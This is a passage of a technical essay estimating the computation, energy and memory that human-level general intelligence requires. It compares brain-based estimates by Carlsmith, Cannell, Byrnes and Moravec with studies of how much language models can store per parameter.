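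The Landauer limit does not show that the brain is close to optimal. Cannell's case is more plausible as a claim about machines engineers know how to make, but it still depends on how much precision synapses need and how far wiring can improve.

The choice of yardstick also explains why Cannell put 2021 graphics chips only one or two orders of magnitude from their limit, while Forethought later found a gap of 6.5 orders. Cannell compares the energy of each transistor switch, a few hundred electronvolts, with the 1 electronvolt that a reliable switch needs. Forethought compares the energy of a whole arithmetic operation with that of 10 ideal erasures. At 1e13 FLOP per joule, one operation uses about 600,000 electronvolts, enough for a couple of thousand switches at Cannell's figure. Forethought assumes that engineers could do without nearly all of these switches, which Cannell takes as given.

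### Where the brain's energy goes

Wolpert told Open Philanthropy that he expected signalling along axons, the long fibres that carry a nerve cell's output, to be very far from Landauer's bound, because a cell uses very complicated machinery to move a single bit along one. But he had worked on ribosomes, which assemble proteins, and found their computation only about two orders of magnitude less efficient than the bound allows. He also presumed that evolution had heavily optimized brains for efficiency, because they use so much energy. He still expected neurons to do much worse than ribosomes, but said that he didn't know.

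An energy audit of the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, supports him on the energy used for signalling. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, estimate that a neuron computes 1e8 times fewer bits per joule than the best possible, a gap about 200 times larger than Yudkowsky's figure. The abstract of a preprint of the same work, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives 0.1 watts for computation in the cortex and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication. These estimates add up the energy needs of separate processes in the cell, so they depend on which processes count as computation.

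Cannell could accept part of this, since he also holds that wiring dominates the energy use of dense computers, and the 3.5 watts is within roughly an order of magnitude of his own minimum. The factor of 1e8 is harder to reconcile with his view. Levy and Calvert measure bits per joule, whereas Cannell counts every synapse's multiplication as useful work at 8-bit precision. A neuron that adds up thousands of inputs to produce a few bits of output therefore looks extremely wasteful by their measure and almost perfectly efficient by his.

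If a machine uses most of its energy to move information, its layout matters as much as the number of operations it performs. Cannell estimates that a graphics processor simulating a brain-sized network would need about 300 kilowatts just to read all the connection strengths from memory 100 times a second. The brain stores these strengths in the synapses themselves, so it only has to send the outputs of its neurons over long distances, and there are far fewer outputs than strengths.

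A less efficient machine might still be affordable. A commenter on the prize announcement pointed out that a server using 1,000 times the brain's power would cost less per hour to run than the local minimum wage. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, its 20 kilowatts would cost $3 an hour. Cannell replied that the world's entire power supply, which he put at under 5 terawatts, could run only 250 million such machines. He agreed that the supply of graphics chips was a much tighter constraint at the time.

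### The price of an operation and the number of operations

Yudkowsky warns against drawing conclusions about machines from the brain's 20 watts. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he argues that it would be absurd to expect AGI once engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He thinks they will use computation just as differently, so counting the brain's operations is no better guide.

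Arithmetic gives an extreme example of the difference. A commenter on the contest results noted that a person takes minutes to multiply two long decimal numbers, a rate of less than 0.008 FLOP/s. At the brain's 20 watts, one multiplication takes about 2,500 joules. A 2025 chip uses around 1e-13 joules. The gap is this large because the brain performs an enormous number of physical events for each multiplication, while a chip's circuits are built for exactly that task, so it doesn't show that chips think 1e16 times more efficiently than people.

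The same could be true of thinking. Even if every synapse worked at the Landauer limit, the brain might use far more of them than an intelligent program would need. One of Cannell's critics made this point about an AI that rewrites its own code. A limit on the efficiency of hardware doesn't rule out large gains from better code. A program that finds a name in a sorted list with 30 comparisons instead of a billion can run on the same chip and use the same energy for each comparison. Cannell believes that the brain's software is reasonably efficient too, but he calls that argument "softer and less quantitative". He supports it mainly with his record of predicting that larger neural networks would succeed.

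At Forethought's limiting efficiency, a mind that needed only the 1.5e7 FLOP/s of a 1995 Pentium would draw half a trillionth of a watt. A mind that needed 1e21 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thinks is probably more than enough, would draw about 33 watts. Thermodynamics permits both, because it sets a minimum energy for each bit erased, but the number of bits a mind has to erase depends on how it thinks.

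## Estimates from the human brain and from smaller brains

The human brain is the only undisputed example of general intelligence, so most estimates of the computation that general intelligence needs start there. If somebody could list every operation a brain performs in a second, a computer that performed the same operations would do the same work. The minimum computation needed per second could therefore be no higher than the number of operations on that list.

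Nobody can currently map all the connections between the nerve cells, or neurons, of a human brain. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that mapping a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, and checking the computer's tracing by hand would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons. Simulating a brain would also take more than a map. Biologists have had one for the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but by 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

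That example comes from Carlsmith's 2020 report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, which also describes an experiment by Jonas and Kording. They used the standard methods of neuroscience to study a simulated 6502, a chip found in early home computers such as the Apple II. They could observe and alter any part of it. The methods revealed interesting patterns but did not explain how the chip processes information.

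Carlsmith therefore uses four methods to look for an amount of computation that would probably be enough. He consulted more than 30 experts, and warns that the way he found them may have favoured people who expect low figures. Even a correct answer would only be an upper bound on the minimum. Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy, expected the brain to be nearly as efficient as possible at some tasks that use most of its resources. If he is right, the computation the brain uses for those tasks would be close to the minimum they need. Carlsmith did not investigate this.

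### Counting the signals

Neurons communicate mainly by brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along the cell's axon to its synapses, where it usually releases chemicals that make the next cell more or less likely to fire. Other processes inside a neuron can affect a person's thinking only by changing the signals the neuron sends, so a model that reproduces those signals accurately can leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry.

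This is the basis of what Carlsmith calls the mechanistic method. For the synapses, the calculation is

synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at each synapse

= (1e14 to 1e15) × (0.1 to 1) × (1 to 100)

= 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s

The brain's average spike rate is lower than many earlier estimates assumed. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several writers used about that rate for the whole brain. But spikes use energy, which limits the average. Carlsmith relies on a calculation by Peter Lennie, who estimated that neurons in the cortex average 0.16 spikes per second and found that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Recordings often suggest higher rates, perhaps because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. The experts Carlsmith spoke to generally used 1 to 10 spikes per second. A rate of 10 would raise the top of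 his range tenfold.

The low figure of 1 FLOP per spike treats a synapse as a simple addition, in which each spike raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the connection. The high figure of 100 leaves room for complications, such as channels that open and close over time to let charged particles into the cell. One researcher allows 40 FLOP per spike for modelling these channels.

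A model must also work out when each neuron fires, which may take about as much computation as modelling the synapses. The brain has at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but a simulation may have to update every neuron a thousand times a second, while a typical synapse receives at most about one spike a second. A simple model of a neuron takes roughly 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s. The classic Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the flow of different ions, takes about a million. Carlsmith allows between 100 and a million FLOP/s for each of 1e11 neurons, which again gives a total of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

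He thinks the computation needed for learning will probably fit in the same range, partly because many of the changes involved are slow, though he calls this a significant source of uncertainty. The brain also uses more diffuse signals, such as gases and electric fields, and signals from cells other than neurons. He expects these to add little, because each is slower, less precise, rarer or less clearly relevant than ordinary spikes.

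Neurons may do more than this. Beniaguev and colleagues, whose work Carlsmith discusses, trained a seven-layer artificial network to predict to the millisecond when a detailed computer model of a cortical neuron, rather than a living cell, would spike. Using a network like that for every neuron could take about 1e21 FLOP/s, but their success doesn't show that a smaller network would have failed. Another group predicted the voltage of a detailed model of a different type of cortical neuron with over 90 percent accuracy, just by adding up the inputs and applying one further transformation to the total.

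The choice between such models depends heavily on where one places the burden of proof. Some neuroscientists start with simple models that have had some success and ask for evidence that more detail is needed, while others start with the full complexity of the cell and ask for evidence that anything can be left out. Both kinds of evidence are hard to get, because nobody can record all the inputs to a neuron in a living brain and nobody knows what task most circuits perform. Carlsmith finds the reasons for going below his range more convincing than the reasons for going above it.

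### From the retina to the whole brain

Another approach is to find a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scale up. Moravec chose the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He assumed that its job is to detect edges and motion at a million points, about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so

100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1e9 instructions per second

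The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which brings the total to 1e14.

Moravec supported this figure with chess. He rated Deep Blue's specialized chips as equal to a general-purpose computer running 3e12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Deep Blue and Kasparov were nearly equal in skill, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no independent measurement of that fraction. Chess programs have since reached the same strength on ordinary computers, so the same reasoning would now give a much lower figure for the brain.

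The scaling is also uncertain. Moravec counts 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, so scaling by neurons instead of volume multiplies the retina's figure by only 1,000 and gives 1e12 for the whole brain. Carlsmith considers factors from 1,000 to a million, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use.

Moravec also underestimated what the retina does. It can anticipate motion, signal that an expected stimulus is missing, and adapt to different lighting. Researchers have trained neural networks to predict the spikes that leave the retina, and Carlsmith estimates that such networks would need 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s for a whole human retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s. Carlsmith doubts that the retina's job requires so much computation. The neuroscientist Markus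 Meister presented a much simpler model in 2016, and its output had a correlation of 80 percent with the responses of real cells to a natural film. The cells' own repeated responses agreed with one another at only 85 to 90 percent.

Carlsmith tries the same approach with the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. The network EfficientNet-B2 classifies an image with about 1e9 FLOP. People recognize roughly ten images a second, so the network would need 1e10 FLOP/s to keep up. Matching human recognition fully might take 100 times as much, or 1e12 FLOP/s. The brain might use 1 percent of the visual cortex for this task, which is 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the whole brain. Dividing 1e12 by that share gives 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith calls both the factor of 100 and the 1 percent "very made-up". Less and more demanding guesses widen the range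 to between 1e13 and 3e17 FLOP/s.

### Energy, communication and the four results together

Carlsmith uses an energy method, based on the Landauer limit, to argue that the brain's computation is unlikely to need more than about 1e19 to 7e21 FLOP/s, depending on the kind of operation and circuit.

His remaining method compares how fast brains and computers move information, on the reasoning that evolution and engineers would both waste resources by building far more computing power than the connections could keep supplied. Christiano estimated that the brain's communication capacity is comparable to or lower than that of a V100, a graphics chip that performs up to 1e14 FLOP/s. The research group AI Impacts treated each spike at a synapse as one step in a search through a network, a task engineers use to rate supercomputers. Eight leading supercomputers performed about 500 to 600 FLOP per step.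 Applying that ratio to the brain gives 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not check either estimate.

| Method | Evidence | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Spikes, synapses and firing | 1e13 to 1e17 |
| Function | Moravec's retina figure, rescaled by Carlsmith | 1e12 to 1e15 (calculations) |
| Function | Neural-network models of the retina | 1e16 to 1e20 |
| Function | Image recognition and the visual cortex | 1e13 to 3e17 |
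| Energy limit | 20 watts and the Landauer limit | at most about 1e19 to 7e21 |
| Communication | Christiano's comparison with a V100 | 1e14 or less |
| Communication | AI Impacts' comparison with supercomputers | 1e16 to 3e17 |

Most of these ranges overlap between 1e13 and 1e17, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Several estimates depend on the same counts of neurons or synapses, and Carlsmith calls them back-of-the-envelope calculations in his summary for Open Philanthropy. He gives most weight to the mechanistic method.

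In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell complains that Carlsmith's range is so wide because it includes too many poorly informed estimates. He multiplies about 2e14 synapses by 0.5 spikes per second and by one to ten operations per spike at each synapse, which gives 1e14 to 1e15 operations per second.

### Byrnes's case for a single graphics card

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes starts from the mechanistic method and lowers two of its numbers. He thinks 1e14 synapses is a much better guess than 1e15, because the higher count seems to come from an unexplained figure in a talk and from generous rounding. That leaves 1e13 to 1e14 spikes arriving at synapses each second. He also thinks 1 FLOP per spike is enough. In a theory of cortical neurons he finds plausible, dendrites do little more than check whether certain combinations of inputs are active, which takes much less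 than 1 FLOP per spike.

The result is 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s before any savings from programming the brain's methods directly. One such saving might come from the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons. Byrnes thinks the whole structure is a workaround for slow nerve signals, a problem a chip would not have. This is why he calls 1e14 very conservative.

Byrnes gives 75 percent odds that a gaming PC with one RTX 4090 (close to 1e14 FLOP/s) could run a von Neumann-level AI at human speed, given three years of work after the method becomes widely known. He gives 85 percent odds that a high-end gaming PC sold in 2033 could run such an AI at no less than a fifth of human speed.

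Cannell accepts the count of 1e14 spikes per second but not the conclusion. In a comment published with the essay, he points out that a graphics card reaches its top speed only when it multiplies dense tables of numbers, in which every input connects to every output. The brain's connections are sparse, so a dense table would have to include the missing ones as zeros, and the card would multiply by all of them. Cannell estimates 1e15 entries, most of them zeros, updated 100 times a second, which comes to 1e17 FLOP/s.

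He adds that a card running a single brain would have to fetch each connection's strength from memory every time it used that connection. At one byte per operation, it would have to read 1e14 bytes a second. An RTX 4090 can read 1e12, so the job would take about 100 cards. Fitting the connections into memory takes even more hardware, which Cannell has estimated at about 1,000 graphics processors of the 2021 generation. Those processors could then run about 1,000 copies at once. On his figures, that averages about one processor per mind, but running even one mind would take all 1,000.

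Byrnes replies that a program need not store every synapse, because he thinks the knowledge in the synapses would fit in much less space. Cannell answers that compressed knowledge takes more computation to use, and that the brain's bulky storage saves computation.

Byrnes tests this answer against GPT-3. He estimates that running the model forwards and backwards over one fragment of text takes 3e11 FLOP. If a tenth of the cortex does similar work and a thought takes 0.3 seconds, the brain spends

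1e14 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 3e12 FLOP

The brain seems to use ten times as much computation as GPT-3, although Cannell's theory predicts that it should use less. Cannell puts GPT-3's figure at 8e11 and considers the brain and GPT-3 roughly equal, given the uncertainties. The usual rule of six operations per parameter gives about 1e12 for GPT-3, which is closer to Cannell's figure and reduces the difference to a factor of three. The comparison is too rough for a factor of three to matter much, because it equates one token with one thought.

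Byrnes lists memory among his doubts, saying that his argument could be deeply confused, in which case an AI might need 10 to 100 terabytes. He also worries about considerations that nobody has thought of and, to a lesser degree, that researchers might find a needlessly complicated program and never notice which small part of it is essential. Cannell's criticism led him to lower his odds slightly. In 2024 he raised his estimate of how much people remember but kept the same odds. His arithmetic figure is well within Carlsmith's range, and his main critic accepts the spike count behind it. The claim about a single card is less certain, because it also requires the mind to fit in a gaming PC's memory.

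### The computation in a lifetime of learning

Multiplying the brain's running cost by the length of an upbringing gives an estimate of a person's training cost. Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, discusses a version by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Thirty years is about 1e9 seconds, so

1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP

Byrnes's later figure of 1e14 FLOP/s over a 20-year upbringing gives a total of about 6e22 FLOP, a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3. The top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, 1e17 FLOP/s, gives 1e26 FLOP over 30 years, less than Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute.

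Computers could also finish this training faster than a child does. DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar used about 1e23 FLOP in 14 days. At that rate, 1e24 FLOP would take 140 days, provided the work could be divided among as many chips. Developers would need to do the training only once because, as Moravec notes, a robot's learning can be copied to other robots, while animals have to learn individually.

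Cotra gave this estimate only 5 percent of the weight in her forecasts. She argued that companies could already have afforded such a training run in 2019, when 1e24 FLOP would have cost about $10 million, and would have done one if it led to a transformative system. Byrnes replies that companies can't run a learning method nobody has discovered. His reply holds only under his essay's assumptions, chiefly that people learn by a method fundamentally different from deep learning and that researchers will eventually find it.

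She also multiplied the lifetime figure by about 1,000 to get 1e27, partly because human products tend to take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to make as their natural counterparts. Byrnes objects that this counts the same inefficiency twice. On the hardware he assumes, 1e15 FLOP/s would draw 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times what the brain uses, so the conversion from neurons to FLOP already accounts for the inefficiency of chips. He expects the right factor to be well below one, because code can do some of what neurons do with less computation. For example, a circuit of 30 neurons might produce a steady rhythm by passing activity around a loop, and a programmer could replace the circuit with one line of code for a sine wave.

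Byrnes is right about the hardware. But engineers might also end up with a worse way of learning than the brain's, and the conversion to FLOP does not account for that. He avoids the problem by assuming that they will already understand how the brain learns.

### What evolution had already paid for

The lifetime figure leaves out the very long evolutionary search that produced the newborn's brain. Byrnes describes one view in which evolution worked a little like a learning algorithm that trained on millions of lifetimes, and filled the brain with finely tuned machinery that programmers will struggle to match. If programmers had to repeat even a million lifetimes of 6e22 FLOP each, the total would be 6e28 FLOP, more than 100 times the estimate for Grok 4.

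Byrnes mostly rejects this view. He accepts that evolution tuned the brain's layout and settings to some extent, but thinks a small team of programmers could find suitable ones by trial and error. The genome's limited size partly supports him because it restricts how much detail evolution could pass on, though even a short specification can be very hard to find.

The amount of computation evolution used does not set a minimum for engineers either. Natural selection can't plan ahead or redesign a brain from scratch, and much of its work went into traits other than intelligence, such as digestion and resistance to disease. Engineers can test an idea on a small model and drop it the same day. They can also borrow what evolution found, as far as they can understand it, although the experiment with the 6502 microprocessor suggests that understanding it will be hard.

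The lifetime figure is therefore an upper bound on the computation needed for training only if a developer already has something as good as a newborn's brain and can give it something like a human upbringing. That upbringing includes learning things that other people have already discovered, such as long division. The figure puts no limit on what it would take to find such a starting system, which could be anything from a few good ideas to more computation than anyone has yet used.

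### Bees, crows and whales

A honey bee has about a million neurons and a billion synapses, yet it can learn more than fixed responses. In 2001, Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained bees in a Y-shaped maze. Each bee saw a colour at the entrance and found sugar water only if it chose the arm marked with the same colour. The researchers then replaced the colours with black and white stripes. The bees still chose the matching arm more often than chance, so they had learned something about sameness that did not depend on particular colours.

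Carlsmith's method, applied to a bee, gives 1e8 to 1e11 FLOP/s for the synapses and 1e8 to 1e12 for the firing of neurons. This assumes that a bee's neurons fire about as often as a person's, which may be wrong. Moravec's rate of 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron gives 1e9, within the same range. The lowest total, 2e8 FLOP/s, is more than ten times what Intel measured for the 66-megahertz Pentium. If Yudkowsky is right about the 1995 home computer, a program could match a person with less computation than the simplest imitation of a bee's neurons would take. This doesn't refute him, because imitating neurons may be a very wasteful way to get even a bee's abilities.

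Moravec made a similar comparison with a housefly, which has about 100,000 neurons. He estimated that the fly matched a computer running 100 million instructions per second, such as the one that steered the self-driving van Navlab in the 1990s. The fly could not follow a road as the van did, but it could land on a ceiling, find food and avoid being swatted.

Crows have one to two billion neurons, roughly 2 percent of the human number. In 2002 researchers at Oxford offered two New Caledonian crows a choice of straight and hooked wires for lifting a bucket of food out of a tube. When one crow took the hooked wire away, the other, Betty, bent the straight wire into a hook and pulled up the bucket. She did this again in most later trials. Biologists have since seen wild-caught crows of the same species bend twigs as they make tools, so Betty may have been adapting an existing habit rather than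 inventing a solution. If computation rises in proportion to neurons, a crow's brain would need about 2e12 FLOP/s based on Byrnes's figure for people, or 2e13 based on Carlsmith's.

Bees and crows show that learning an abstract rule or making a tool takes far less than a human brain. They don't provide an upper bound on the computation that general intelligence needs, because no bee or crow can learn the range of work that people do. Christiano's idea that a crow-sized mind designed for science could outdo people remains a conjecture.

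The number of neurons in a brain doesn't by itself determine how intelligent an animal is. According to figures that Cannell collected, an elephant has about 250 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but only 6 billion of them are in the neocortex, the outer part of a mammal's brain, where people have about 20 billion. The neocortex count isn't enough either, because the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons there. Something else must separate people from whales, perhaps the way the neurons are connected, or language, or hands and the chance to learn from what earlier generations wrote down.

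## How much information a general intelligence must take in and store

To learn from what earlier generations wrote down, a mind has to take in the information and store at least some of it. Even the best-designed program must do both, so these requirements give the firmest lower bounds available on the resources general intelligence needs.

Suppose one of 1,000 sealed envelopes may contain a prize ticket. Anyone who wants to be certain that none does has to open them all. In the same way, a program whose answer could depend on any part of its input has to read the whole input, and reading takes operations.

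Counting the possible states of a memory gives a lower bound on how much a machine needs. A memory of n bits can be in 2^n different states. There are 2^100 possible results of 100 coin tosses, so a machine that must remember exactly whichever one occurs needs at least 100 bits. Better programming can't reduce this number, because the tosses follow no pattern. A program doesn't have to store a table of square roots, however, because it can calculate each root when it needs it.

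Neither bound can be proved for general intelligence without an exact description of it. Reading requires a minimum number of operations per second, while remembering requires a minimum amount of memory and may add very little computation.

### Testing the 286

Full video is too much for a 286, and even a much easier visual task looks too hard for it at first. Suppose a 286 running at 12.5 megahertz has to catch a ball thrown from a few metres away, using three greyscale frames of 320 by 240 pixels. A simple image filter combines each pixel with its eight neighbours, which takes nine multiplications at 13 clock cycles each and nine additions at 7:

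9 × 13 + 9 × 7 = 180 cycles per pixel

One frame takes 1.1 seconds and three take 3.3, by which time the ball has landed.

A better program can avoid most of this work. If the ball is large enough in the picture, the program can find it by checking one pixel in 16, which takes 0.07 seconds. It can then track the ball by processing only a small window around where the ball should appear next. A window of 40 by 40 pixels takes about 0.02 seconds.

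Human vision takes similar shortcuts. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, note that people see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze. The whole scene seems sharp because they can look at any part of it. The eye also compresses its input. According to *The restless brain*, about 1e10 bits per second reach the retina, 1e6 leave it and 1e4 reach the layer of the visual cortex that receives them. Zheng and Meister give a higher figure for the optic nerve, which carries the retina's output, of up to 1e8 bits per second, but this is a maximum for strongly stimulated cells.

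A 286 could execute at least 100 instructions for each of those 1e4 bits, but something else would first have to compress the visual input, as the retina does. A camera that averages blocks of pixels before sending them moves that computation from the 286 to another chip.

For a program that works only with text, the input bound is very small. Zheng and Meister estimate that people read at 28 to 45 bits per second, which is about 28 to 45 characters per second because English carries roughly 1 bit per character. At that rate, even the slowest 286 could execute more than 20,000 instructions per character.

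Memory is a more serious problem. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes observes that the 286 can directly address only 16 megabytes of memory, and that even a superintelligence couldn't fit more information than that into it. He suspects that this is too little knowledge to do what people do, and that the chip is too slow to compensate by working things out again when needed. For a vocabulary of 20,000 words, 16 megabytes allows about 800 bytes per word, enough for a decent dictionary entry. But that leaves no room for the program or for anything else the machine should know.

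A hard disk would help, because a program can copy information from it into memory when needed. Finding a record on a 1980s disk took a few hundredths of a second, which is fast enough for looking up an occasional fact, such as somebody's birthday, but far too slow for knowledge that the program uses at every step. The address space therefore strictly limits how much information the processor can access directly, but not how much the computer can store.

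Alan Turing gave an early estimate of the memory required. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) quotes his 1950 remark that he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 1e9 binary digits to play the imitation game well, "at any rate against a blind man". This is 125 megabytes, about seven times what a 286 can address. Turing's test was much easier than general intelligence. He predicted that after five minutes of questions, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of telling the machine from a person. He thought the brain's capacity was probably near the low end of a range from 1e10 to 1e15 bits, and that most of it held visual impressions.

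### How much a person stores

Byrnes originally estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of learned information. He guesses that at least a tenth of the cortex mainly stores information that a large language model also contains, such as grammar, vocabulary and celebrity gossip. GPT-3 could probably fit into 100 gigabytes, and he guesses that it contains 100 times as much of this information as any person does. A person would then hold about 1 gigabyte of it in a tenth of the cortex, which implies about 10 gigabytes for the whole cortex. He adds that permanently storing 100 bits every second for 25 years would also add up to 10 gigabytes, and that this rate seems, if anything, too high.

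A commenter objected that the estimate is circular because it assumes that a 2022 language model already contains everything needed for human-level language. Scaling up from a tenth of the cortex to the whole is also uncertain, since sight, hearing and movement might need more information than language does. Byrnes replies that neural networks already do fairly well at recognizing speech, analysing images and controlling robots. He believes each of these networks would compress to less than a gigabyte, and asks what a brain could be storing in hundreds of gigabytes.

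Zheng and Meister provide a separate check by measuring how quickly people take in and use information. An advanced typist types 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. Each character carries about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. A champion who solved a Rubik's cube blindfolded first inspected it for 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or 12 bits per second. Memorizing a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds works out to 18 bits per second. They consider 10 bits per second typical of human behaviour, although some tasks in their survey reach 30 to 50.

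Cook (2026) reports in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* that a person who never slept would take in less than 4 gigabytes in 100 years at 10 bits per second. Cook compares this with a storage capacity of about 50 terabytes, based on 1e14 synapses with 5 bits each. A 20-year-old who had slept eight hours a night would have taken in about half a gigabyte. At the same rate, the 286's 16 megabytes would fill up in less than eight months.

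The rate counts only differences that matter to the task, not everything that enters memory. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, pressing the same key slightly harder doesn't change the text, so it adds nothing to the rate. People may store many things that such tasks never test. Zheng and Meister argue that unconscious learning adds little. In one experiment, kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, so the edges they saw had orientations within a range of about 40 degrees instead of 180. Even if their brains adapted perfectly, they learned only about 2 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 180/40. This argument is good for patterns that are the same everywhere in a scene, but less convincing for thousands of familiar faces or the ability to play the violin.

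In June 2024 Byrnes called his 10-gigabyte limit "pretty shaky" and said he was more comfortable with 100 gigabytes, because some people have exceptional memories. Kim Peek, for example, supposedly memorized 9,000 or even 12,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes thinks that 9,000 books might take 3 gigabytes, or substantially more if Peek stored them less efficiently. Peek could also memorize phone books, which are harder to compress than prose.

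The books alone don't justify such a large increase. If each contained half a million characters, then at 1 bit per character all 9,000 would come to about 0.6 gigabytes. At the reading speeds that Zheng and Meister report, reading them would take three to five years without a break. They also consider the evidence for photographic memory weak, because anyone who had one should win memory contests easily. The world record holder for memorizing binary digits managed only about 5 per second. Even if every story about Peek were true, the stories would show how much a brain can hold, not how much general intelligence needs, because most people are generally intelligent without having memorized a library.

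Byrnes also admitted that he had not clearly distinguished stored information from storage capacity. A network with 100 billion random parameters (adjustable numbers) that has trained on a single fragment of text has a huge capacity but holds almost no useful information. He now thinks that spare capacity helps a mind learn, because the mind can keep track of a vast number of hypotheses, nearly all of them false, in case evidence gradually builds up for one of them. A program that had finished learning could discard the false ones.

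A general intelligence never finishes learning, so it may need some of this extra space permanently. Byrnes guesses that updating unlikely hypotheses accounts for less than 1 percent of the signals at synapses, and that the rest of the brain's work could use a much smaller, compressed store. Cannell argued that compressed knowledge takes more computation to use, and in the comments he gives three-dimensional scenes as an example. A neural network can store a scene very compactly, but it has to use all its parameters to work out what is at one point. An index arranged as a tree takes more space but needs only a few look-ups. Cannell accepts that the brain's true information content is probably much smaller than 1e14 bytes, but he doesn't think an efficient mind could be that small.

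### What language models can hold

Experiments on language models show how much one kind of program can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented biographies for up to 20 million people. They chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random, so a model couldn't infer them and had to remember them. They then trained models from scratch on the biographies and calculated the minimum number of bits each model must have stored to be as accurate as it was.

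The models stored about 2 bits per parameter. Each biography contains roughly 47 bits of random choices, so a model with 100 million parameters could learn about 4 million people. Each fact had to appear 1,000 times in training to reach this capacity. With 100 appearances, the capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, the capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful passages with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of two.

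Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings instead of facts. They measured how many bits the trained model saved when it was used to compress the strings. As they added more strings, the total saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the bits used to store each parameter raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. On real text, the models memorized until they were full and then began to learn general patterns.

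The result depends on the task and the training. A similar experiment with random labels in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. Converting the figures into the size of model needed for Byrnes's two estimates gives:

| Measurement | Bits per parameter | Parameters for 10 GB | Parameters for 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, random strings | 3.6 | 22 billion | 220 billion |
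| Allen-Zhu and Li, facts seen 1,000 times | 2 | 40 billion | 400 billion |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, facts seen 100 times | 1 | 80 billion | 800 billion |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, random labels | 0.8 | 100 billion | 1 trillion |

These numbers describe existing networks, and other kinds of program could do better. An ordinary disk needs 10 gigabytes of space to store 10 gigabytes of information, while the networks in the first two rows would need about 40. That figure assumes two bytes per parameter for the networks Morris and colleagues used and one byte for Allen-Zhu and Li's, which could be reduced to that size without losing capacity. Reducing Allen-Zhu and Li's models to half a byte made them less efficient, because they then held only 0.7 bits per parameter. A network of this kind with 10 gigabytes of knowledge wouldn't fit in the 24 gigabytes of memory on an RTX 4090, the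 card that Byrnes thinks is probably enough for a human-level mind.

Ten gigabytes may also be more factual knowledge than anyone has. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or 1.75 gigabytes. If people do store 10 gigabytes, most of it must be something other than the kind of facts found in Wikipedia and textbooks.

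Storing more knowledge doesn't require a proportional increase in computation. A mixture-of-experts model contains many specialized blocks, called experts, and each fragment of text passes through only a few of them. Allen-Zhu and Li tested such models with 32 experts. The models used 8.8 percent of their parameters at a time, but their storage capacity was only 1.3 times lower than that of ordinary models.

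People don't seem to search everything they know either. Byrnes imagines Alice showing Bob a painting and asking whether it reminds him of anything. It doesn't, until she mentions a silly drawing she made of him in eighth grade. If Bob's brain checked every memory against everything he saw, he wouldn't have needed the hint. Byrnes concludes that most of a person's knowledge is probably dormant at any given moment. An RTX 4090 could read all 10 gigabytes 100 times a second, but he expects a mind would rarely need to.

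### How short the inherited program is

A newborn has learned very little, but it already has a brain that can learn. The instructions for building that brain must fit in the human genome or in the machinery of the egg that reads it. The genome has about 3.1 billion letters, each one of four, so each carries at most 2 bits:

3.1e9 × 2 = 6.2e9 bits, or about 0.8 gigabytes

The human genome holds about 0.8 gigabytes, far too little for a wiring diagram of the brain. Naming one neuron out of 1e11 takes about 37 bits, so a list of where each of 1e14 synapses leads would take more than 400 terabytes, over half a million times the size of the genome. The genome must instead contain general rules for growing a brain and changing it in response to experience. It also holds instructions for the rest of the body, so the part that makes people intelligent is presumably much smaller than 0.8 gigabytes.

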